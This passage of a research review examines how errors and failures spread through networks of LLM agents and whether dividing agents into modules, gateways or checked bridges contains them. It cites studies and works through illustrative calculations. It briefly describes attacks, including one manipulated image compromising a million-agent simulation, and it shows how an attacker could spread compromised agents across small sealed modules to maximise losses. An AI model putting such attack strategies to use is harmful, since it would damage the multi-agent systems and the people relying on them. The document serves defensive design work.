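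The experiment could not have detected reinforcement across rounds, because each agent was questioned only once, when the error first reached it. It shows that a single contact can be enough to pass on the error when the agent has reason to trust that contact over its own source. This finding is compatible with the S-shaped curves, which also shifted sharply with the reliability of the source.

### Two groups joined by a bridge

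*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of modularity. Ten identical agents, based on Qwen2.5 7B, played six games for 20 rounds each. They could not send messages, but after the first round, 40 observation links let each agent see the past actions of some others.

The study compared four network layouts: one with hubs, one in which every agent had the same number of links, one that mixed the group well, and one with two groups joined by a bridge. The last layout had a modularity (Q) of 0.45. Since the network has 20 linked pairs, this corresponds to two groups of five with 19 pairs inside the groups and one between them.

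Layout mattered most in three games where individual and collective interests conflict. In the public goods game, contributions to a shared pool benefit the group but reduce the contributor's own payoff. The second game is the same, except that the pool returns nothing until total contributions reach a threshold. In the third, agents want to visit a bar, but everyone there loses out if it gets too crowded. The table gives average welfare, which is the agents' total payoff with later rounds weighted slightly less.

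| | Hubs | Equal degrees | Well mixed | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 |
| Crowded bar | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The two-group network did worst in all three games, with welfare 13 to 33 per cent below that of the best layout. Layout made little difference in the other three games, where copying others generally helps the group. In two of these, both coordination games, the two-group network had the highest average welfare, but chance could explain the difference. In the third, an exploration game, welfare differed by less than 2 per cent between layouts.

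Ilami and Heydari suggest that each group settled into harmful behaviour on its own because it had too little contact with the other group to be corrected. Their records support part of this account. Agents moved towards the actions of the peers they could observe in five of the six games, and moved away from them in the bar game, which rewards doing so.

However, the evidence against modularity itself is weaker than the ranking suggests. The two-group network was clearly worse than the equal-degree network, whose modularity (Q) was just 0.19, only in the first game. In the other two games, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The two-group network also had the most clustering and spread information most slowly across the whole network, so four layouts are too few to separate the effects of modularity, clustering and slow spread.

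Welfare is also a different outcome from cascade size, because if free-riding starts independently in both groups, welfare falls everywhere even though free-riding never spreads across the bridge. All agents received a summary of the whole group's result after every round, so even the two-group layout did not isolate them. The experiment tested no layout between Q = 0.19 and Q = 0.45, so it could easily have missed a best or worst value in that range.

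### Fixed neighbours and committed minorities

Querying a language model for every decision becomes expensive in large populations. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates up to 100,000 agents using tables of probabilities that describe how four language models respond in a simple game. In each round, two agents each choose one of two words and succeed if they choose the same one. Each agent remembers its last five interactions.

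Agreement usually took longer on sparse networks. With the model QwQ, populations in which every agent had four neighbours took up to 12 times as long as those in which any two agents could meet. Another experiment isolated the effect of fixed neighbours by reshuffling all the links before every interaction while preserving each agent's number of links. Agreement was faster with reshuffling in 31 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, and slower in only three. Fixed neighbours can support a local convention that conflicts with the one used by the rest of the population.

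Fixed neighbours can also make agreement possible. Agents based on Llama 3.1 never settled on either "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other. They always did on the two networks where the number of neighbours varied least, at every population size tested. Reshuffling the links made agreement disappear again. Fixed neighbours can therefore either hold back a convention or allow one to form, even in networks without modules.

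Passaro and colleagues next asked how many agents must permanently promote the other word to overturn an established convention. The table gives the median share of agents needed in populations of 10,000. It also gives the share of all link ends that these agents hold, calculated from the networks' degree distributions.

| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents, very unequal degrees | Share of link ends | Share of agents, more even degrees | Share of link ends |
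|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Random agents | 16% | 16% | 13% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 17% | 15% | 13% |

A committed minority can be much smaller if it is made up of hubs, but in each network it needs about the same share of link ends wherever its members are. Hubs' advantage therefore seems to come from the number of interactions they take part in, not from any other feature of their position. This might not hold in a modular network, where it could also matter whether those links stay inside a module or cross between modules.

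With most language models, populations were easier to tip when agents were connected in a network than when anyone could meet anyone. With Phi-4, for example, overturning the population's preferred word required 29 per cent of agents to be committed to another word when anyone could meet anyone, but 13 per cent when each agent had four neighbours. Llama showed the reverse, with thresholds of 24 and 31 per cent. These networks had no planted modules and, unlike the seeds in the two-module model, the committed agents were never concentrated in one part of the network.

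Agents that choose their own contacts may create hubs without anyone planning them. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports experiments with 100 agents in which types of agent that were already prominent attracted more connections. Accurate evidence spread where stronger models became central, but false claims spread more where weaker models did.

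### The modules of Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, lets researchers study agent networks outside the laboratory. Agents post in topic communities called submolts. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 active accounts over the forum's first 12 days. They built one network by linking agents that had posted in the same submolt, and another by linking each commenter to the agent whose post it commented on.

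| Network | Agents | Communities found | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared submolts, 100 best-connected agents, weaker links removed | 100 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Shared submolts, only those with up to 100 members | 804 | 99 | 0.90 |
| Shared submolts, strongest 10% of links | 9,999 | 79 | 0.65 (adjusted) |
| Comments | 14,067 | 56 | 0.30 (adjusted) |

The same platform can thus appear weakly divided or almost completely fragmented. The value of 0.90 largely follows from how the researchers built the network. Linking everyone who posted in a submolt turns each submolt into a fully connected group, and 88 per cent of agents posted in only one. Removing the large submolts, which join most agents together, leaves small groups with few links between them.

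Price and colleagues doubled the amount that Q subtracts for links expected by chance, in order to find smaller communities. The same division would score higher under the usual definition, so the adjusted values are not directly comparable with the others.

The comment network comes closer than the submolt network to showing who influences whom, because a commenter has presumably seen the post, while two agents in the same submolt may never have read each other. About 70 per cent of the comment network's links ran between communities, compared with 35 per cent in the network of strong submolt links. But the comment network is incomplete, because the data include at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments.

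Two other measurements also suggest fairly weak modules. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Q of 0.303 with 14 communities in a network of replies, and *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports 0.352 in a network with about four links per agent. A random network this sparse would have a Q of about 0.48, according to the same physics estimate that gave 0.31 for ten links per node, so 0.352 alone is not evidence of real divisions. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) provides a better test. It compares Moltbook with random networks that have the same degrees and finds substantially higher modularity in Moltbook.

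Estimates of clustering vary even more. In the reply network, C is 0.043 for the network as a whole but 0.470 when averaged over agents. The two figures differ because agents with many contacts supply most of the connected triples, few of which close, while the average gives every agent equal weight. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, reports 0.39 to 0.49 for the whole network and 0.61 to 0.75 for the average, depending on which interactions count as links.

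We can't tell from these figures how far a belief would spread on Moltbook. Only about 1 per cent of links between commenters and authors there are mutual, so influence is mostly one-way, whereas most of the theory assumes that neighbours influence each other. Half of the accounts were visibly active for less than two and a half minutes, which may leave little time for reinforcement. Price and colleagues also could not tell which accounts were acting autonomously and which ones people were directing.

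Connections between communities depend heavily on a few agents. In one of the networks in *MoltGraph*, 1 per cent of agents accounted for 46 per cent of all betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between others. The average share of bridges could therefore poorly predict whether a cascade would spread from one community to another.

### Would an intermediate optimum appear?

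No published experiment appears to have tested whether cascades among language-model agents are largest at an intermediate modularity. A test would need to start a belief in one module and vary the share of links that bridge modules while keeping the total number of links fixed. Banerjee and Moghaddas varied clustering, Niu and colleagues varied the number of links, Ilami and Heydari compared only one strongly modular layout with three others, and Passaro and colleagues varied how unequal the agents' degrees were. Population size need not prevent such a test, since Curato and Lillo reproduced the optimum in networks of 1,000 nodes, and Baumann and Starnini simulated that many agents with live queries.

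In the two-module model with many neighbours per node, modules reduce the number of seeds needed for a global cascade only if θ is below 0.5. If the measured thresholds are read as fractions of ten peers, the threshold for a plausible commuting time, 0.33, would meet this condition. A global cascade would then need seeds in about 25 per cent of agents if all the seeds were in one module at the optimal modularity, compared with 33 per cent without modules. Mistral's thresholds for the borderline and implausible temperatures, 0.52 and 0.99, would be too high for modules to reduce the number of seeds needed.

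These predictions treat an S-shaped curve as a sharp threshold. Real agents sometimes adopt a claim below the threshold, and repeated prompting gives them more chances to do so. That would lower the effective threshold, which could bring less plausible claims into the range where an optimum exists. But if agents also adopt claims that no peer has endorsed, the optimum could eventually disappear, as in the earlier calculation for spontaneous adoption. Experiments that show each agent only a count of its peers also leave out that agents in use exchange arguments, remember earlier conversations and run on different models.

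## Would dividing an ecosystem of AI agents into modules contain failures?

Whether modules contain a failure depends on how it spreads and where it starts. Having few bridges between modules protects the rest of the system from a failure large enough to take over the module where it begins. But it can make a smaller failure worse, because it cuts agents off from healthy outside contacts that would have kept them below the threshold at which they fail too. If one contact is enough to pass a failure on, a few bridges are almost as bad as many.

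### Modules and bridges in practice

A module is a group of agents that take most of their inputs from one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the example of a company where the agent that processes new hires must coordinate with IT agents that grant access and finance agents that set up pay. Each department's agents form a module, and the hand-offs between departments are bridges.

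Messages are the most visible links between agents, but two agents are also linked if one writes to a memory that the other reads, if one can alter a tool that the other calls, or if both use a common service, such as a search index, that stores what they submit. Sharing an underlying model doesn't link agents in this way, because nothing passes between them, but it can make them fail at the same time.

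### What researchers have proposed and tested

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a variety of models, watching for correlated behaviour, releasing updates gradually and securing the systems that many others depend on. It also suggests simulating networks of agents to find out which resist failure best.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose boundaries in two 2025 papers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they treat the permeability of a market for AI agents as a design choice. They expect partly isolated markets to help limit contagion, but consider a fully sealed one useless. They also point out that no single company or government controls permeability, so changing it takes coordination. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that agents should reach outside data only through vetted gateways, and that people should check agents' outputs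 before they affect real-world systems.

Tests have concentrated on attacks. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and others in which one manipulated image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the network's size. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists attacks on multi-agent platforms that ran arbitrary code in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, but calls spread between agents the least studied part of agent security. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) also find less systematic work on isolation between agents than on attacks through users or web pages. They think that dividing memory, separating privileges and monitoring the network may be more durable defences than filtering prompts.

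A few studies compare network structures. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reports that systems of medical agents with a shared pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised ones absorbed local errors. Niu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and others in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors and still passed on useful information. Neither result shows how many bridges to allow between modules, so for now designers have to rely on models.

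### A design example

Suppose 1,000 agents form two modules of 500, A and B, and each agent has 20 links on average. A designer can choose among four arrangements with the same total number of links:

- sealed modules, with no bridges;
- few bridges, where an average agent has two bridges and 18 inside links (μ = 0.1);
- an intermediate number, with five bridges and 15 inside links (μ = 0.25);
- unrestricted contact, with ten of each (μ = 0.5).

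Three kinds of failure can occur. Two need reinforcement, meaning that an agent fails once more than 40 per cent of its neighbours have failed. The small one of these starts in 34 per cent of module A (170 agents), and the large one starts in half of module A (250 agents). The third kind starts with a single agent and spreads along each link with a probability of 10 per cent. All failures are permanent.

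The table gives the expected share of all agents lost, including those that fail at the start. The first two rows come from the tree-like equations for the two-module model of Nematzadeh and colleagues. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast for any real system.

| Failure | Sealed | Few bridges | Intermediate | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, needs reinforcement | 50% | 50% | 100% | 18% |
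| Large, needs reinforcement | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Passes by a single contact | 32% | 63% | 63% | 63% |

The small failure follows the same pattern as in the two-module model. It barely spreads when contact is unrestricted, because only 17 per cent of the neighbours of an agent in A have failed at the start.

The larger failure reverses the ranking. Even with unrestricted contact, 25 per cent of an agent's neighbours have failed, which is above the critical 21.7 per cent, so the whole system fails, whereas having few bridges would have saved B.

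For the single-contact failure, the share of links that are bridges makes no difference unless it is zero. Each failed agent passes the failure to two others on average. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the standard equation for the share S of agents that such an outbreak reaches,

S = 1 − e^(−RS),

where R is the average number of agents to which each failed agent passes the failure. At R = 2, S is 0.80. A random first agent also has an 80 per cent chance of starting such an outbreak, so the expected loss is 0.80 × 0.80, or about 63 per cent. Sealing the modules halves it.

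### The best design depends on the mix of failures

The designer has to choose before knowing which type of failure will occur. Multiplying the loss from each type of failure by its probability and adding the results gives the expected loss per failure.

| Small / large / single-contact failures | Sealed | Few bridges | Intermediate | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 46% | 53% | 93% | **43%** |
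| 40% / 40% / 20% | **46%** | 53% | 93% | 60% |
| 20% / 30% / 50% | **41%** | 57% | 82% | 65% |

If the agents need some contact between modules, the choice is between few bridges and unrestricted contact. Compared with unrestricted contact, few bridges reduce the loss by 50 percentage points in a large failure but increase it by 32 in a small one, so unrestricted contact is better if small failures are more than about 1.6 times as common as large ones. Single-contact failures don't affect this choice, because both designs lose the same amount in them.

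The intermediate design never does better than either of the other two, though a designer might choose it as a compromise between safety and cooperation.

The boundary between "few" and "intermediate" also depends on the agents' threshold. In the experiments by Banerjee and Moghaddas, plausible claims needed far fewer endorsements than implausible ones, so the same network could stop an implausible claim but let a plausible one spread.

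### More modules, with plenty of bridges

Using more modules can remove the dangerous middle range. Suppose the 1,000 agents form five modules of 200, and each agent has eight links inside its module and three bridges to each of the other four. If one module fails completely, each agent in the other modules has only three failed neighbours out of 20, or 15 per cent, so those modules survive. About 20 per cent of the agents fail, even though 60 per cent of all links are bridges.

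With three bridges to each other module, dividing the agents into modules works only if the failure stays in one module. If two modules fail, 30 per cent of the remaining agents' neighbours have failed, and the remaining agents fail too. With two bridges, the figure would be 20 per cent, and the remaining three modules would just survive.

Smaller modules are also easier to take over. An isolated module of 500 falls once about 109 of its agents have failed, but a module of 100 needs only about 22. An attacker who can compromise 170 agents could bring down 700 by putting 24 in each of seven sealed modules of 100. Putting all 170 in one of two sealed modules of 500 would bring down only 500. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about single-contact outbreaks. Dividing the agents into m sealed modules limits an outbreak to S/m of them, or 10 per cent with eight modules at R = 2, but an attacker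 who can start one in every module can still reach 80 per cent.

A module must also be large enough to be useful. In the example from Niu and colleagues, an agent needed 16 neighbours to reach 90 per cent accuracy by majority vote, so a sealed module would need at least 17 members.

### Moving links or removing them

A designer who starts with unrestricted contact between agents can reduce the links between modules by replacing them with links within modules or by deleting them. The choice hardly matters for failures that need reinforcement from several contacts to spread, but it matters a lot for failures that spread through a single contact.

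| Average links per agent | Small failure | Large failure | Single-contact failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 inside, 2 bridges | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 10 inside, 2 bridges | 52% | 52% | 10% |
| 6 inside, 6 bridges | 21% | 100% | 10% |

Cutting the number of links from 20 to 12 lowers R from 2 to 1.2, which makes outbreaks rarer and smaller. The benefit is the same however those 12 links are divided within and between modules. But it disappears if agents send the same number of messages over fewer links, because each remaining link then carries more. This happens in the model of Niu and colleagues, where each sender has a fixed budget.

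The drawback is that sparser networks tip more easily when failures need reinforcement. With 12 links per agent, the critical share falls to about 19 per cent.

### Spreading bridges out or using gateways

In the intermediate design, module B fails because the bridges are spread over all its agents. Suppose instead that 25 gateway agents in each module handle all contact with the other module, and that each gateway has more links outside its module than inside. If A fails, B's gateways fail too, but they make up only 5 per cent of B, too few to make the rest fail. About 53 per cent of all agents are then lost, instead of 100 per cent.

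The drawback is that ordinary agents in A no longer have healthy contacts outside it. The small failure, which barely spreads when every agent has ten bridges, would take over A if only the gateways had bridges. Gateways also do little to stop a single-contact failure. If each gateway is linked to all 25 on the other side, one failed gateway passes the failure to 2.5 of them on average.

Gateways are few, so they are easier to monitor, but their errors matter more. In experiments by Zhang and Krishnamurthy, false content that started with central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while false content from peripheral agents often stayed contained. Accurate evidence also spread best from central agents. These findings are a reason to use the most reliable agents as gateways and to send corrections through them.

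### Checks at the bridges

A check that stops false messages but lets others through avoids the main drawback of removing bridges, since agents in the failing module still receive messages from healthy ones. The check doesn't have to be very accurate. In the intermediate design, A's failure spreads to B because agents in B have 25 per cent of their links to A, but B survives if the check stops about one in eight of the false messages. This assumes that an agent treats a contact as healthy after the check stops a false message from that contact. If the agent ignores the contact altogether, the check gives the agent less protection.

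Checks do more when there are more bridges, because more messages then pass through them. Suppose that checks stop half of all false messages between modules:

| Design | Large failure, no checks | Large failure, with checks | Single-contact, no checks | Single-contact, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few bridges | 50% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Unrestricted | 100% | 27% | 63% | 34% |

With checks, unrestricted contact works better than few bridges against all three failures, as it already did against the small one without them. This requires checking half of all messages instead of a tenth.

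The calculation assumes that each message has an independent chance of being caught, but a false claim that gets past a check once may get past it every time. Nagaraj and Lee suggest two controls that do not rely on recognising false content. One labels where each input came from, so that an agent can tell its owner's instructions from a peer's. The other ensures that a peer's request never carries the owner's permissions. Jing and colleagues warn that labels may be lost when agents summarise or retrieve text, and call for tests of this.

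### Cutting bridges after a failure starts

Cutting the bridges between modules only in an emergency could allow open contact in normal times and isolation in a crisis, but it can also turn a small failure into a large one. With unrestricted contact, the small failure stalls at 18 per cent of all agents. If an operator sees it and cuts every bridge, the agents in A keep only their ten inside links, and 34 per cent of their remaining neighbours have failed. This is well above the critical level for agents with ten links, which is 18 per cent of neighbours, so the whole module fails.

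An early cut is right for the other two failures. It confines the large failure to module A, and it lowers R for the single-contact failure from 2 to 1, so the number of new failures stops growing. But an automatic breaker that trips at any sign of trouble would also cut during the small failure, when it shouldn't, so an operator needs to know how a failure spreads before deciding whether to cut.

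Operators may have little time during a failure to find out whether modules will contain it. In the flash crash of 2010, as Hammond and colleagues recount, the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* concludes that safeguards must be in place beforehand, because people often cannot supervise such systems in real time. Operators could measure thresholds in advance, as Baumann and Starnini did, and set separate rules for different kinds of failure. Nagaraj and Lee argue that for irreversible actions, such as a payment that nobody can recall, detection comes too late and only prevention works.

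### Every module may run on the same model

Modules help most when a failure starts in one place, but a flaw in a shared model can start failures everywhere. Suppose it disables 250 agents, as many as in the large failure, but with 125 in each module. A quarter of every agent's neighbours have then failed, whatever the share of bridges, and all four designs lose every agent. Sealing the modules no longer saves any agents, though it saved half of them when the failure was concentrated.

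Nagaraj and Lee show why adding agents does not help either. In their example, there is a 3 per cent chance of a shared shock. If the harm the shock does to each agent counts as 1, the expected harm per agent is 0.18. But in the worst 5 per cent of cases, the average harm per agent is 0.75, however many agents there are. Without the shared shock, the average in the worst 5 per cent of cases would be 0.15 for a very large population.

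Designers usually guard against shared flaws by using different models, but how they distribute the models also matters. With only two models, mixing them evenly in each module is a mistake, because a flaw that disables one model takes out half of every module, and the other half then fails too. Giving each module its own model limits the loss to one module if few bridges connect the modules. With ten equally common models, mixing is better, because a flaw in one disables only 10 per cent of each module and the failure hardly spreads.

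Different models may still share flaws if developers trained them on similar data. They may also start to fail together because they respond to one another. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If agents defer to one another more under stress, λ rises for all of them at once, and harm rises everywhere even if the agents share no model or tool. Separate modules would reduce this risk only if they faced stress at different times.

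Nobody has tested whether deference rises under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. Some models followed the crowd when that was profitable if they were instructed to maximise profit, so operators may be able to influence deference through their prompts.

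### Hidden links can undo the division

Suppose the designer has chosen few bridges, but agents in B also take an average of three of their 20 inputs from a memory shared with A instead of from their own module. The diagram still shows two bridges per agent because it omits the links through the memory. If A fails and fills the memory with false entries, 25 per cent of the inputs to B come from failed sources. If the number of such inputs varies between agents as the number of links does, B fails too, as it would in the intermediate design.

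Failures that can spread through a single contact need even fewer hidden links. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared credentials, from links that let one agent put text in front of another. Each failed agent might cause 0.8 further failures through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. The outbreak would die out if it had only one of these routes, but together they give R = 1.2, enough for it to reach 31 per cent of a very large population. If the operator divides only the technical links into modules, R stays the same and persuasive messages still pass between modules.

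Operators can look for hidden links by planting a harmless marked claim in one module and checking whether it turns up in others. They can also give each module its own memory and allow only checked entries to pass between modules. Some dependencies will remain, particularly on outside services that many companies use. Reid and colleagues limit their guidance to agents under one organisation's control, where such an audit is feasible. In an open market, nobody may be able to see all the links.

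### Separation costs cooperation and outside correction

Sealed modules have the lowest expected loss in two of the three mixes, but the calculation omits the benefits of bridges. Under the second mix, sealing the modules instead of keeping few bridges reduces the expected loss by about six percentage points per failure. If there is one failure a year and each lost agent would have to be replaced after a month without output, the reduction is worth about 0.5 per cent of annual output. Sealing is then worthwhile only if contact between modules adds less than that to output.

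Isolation can also let harmful behaviour persist, which is how Ilami and Heydari explain the poor results of their two-group network. But their other experiments show that letting agents observe one another can also do harm. In the public goods game with a threshold, average welfare was 3,628 when agents could not observe one another and 3,057 with 40 random observation links. It recovered with somewhat more links, but was lowest, at 2,793, when every agent could observe all the others. The group also did best without observation in the ordinary public goods game.

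Those agents were not completely isolated, because each received a summary of the whole group's result after every round. A designer could similarly limit direct contact between modules while giving every agent the overall results and any corrections. But a false correction sent through this shared channel could reach every module at once, so the channel would need stricter checks than any ordinary bridge between modules.
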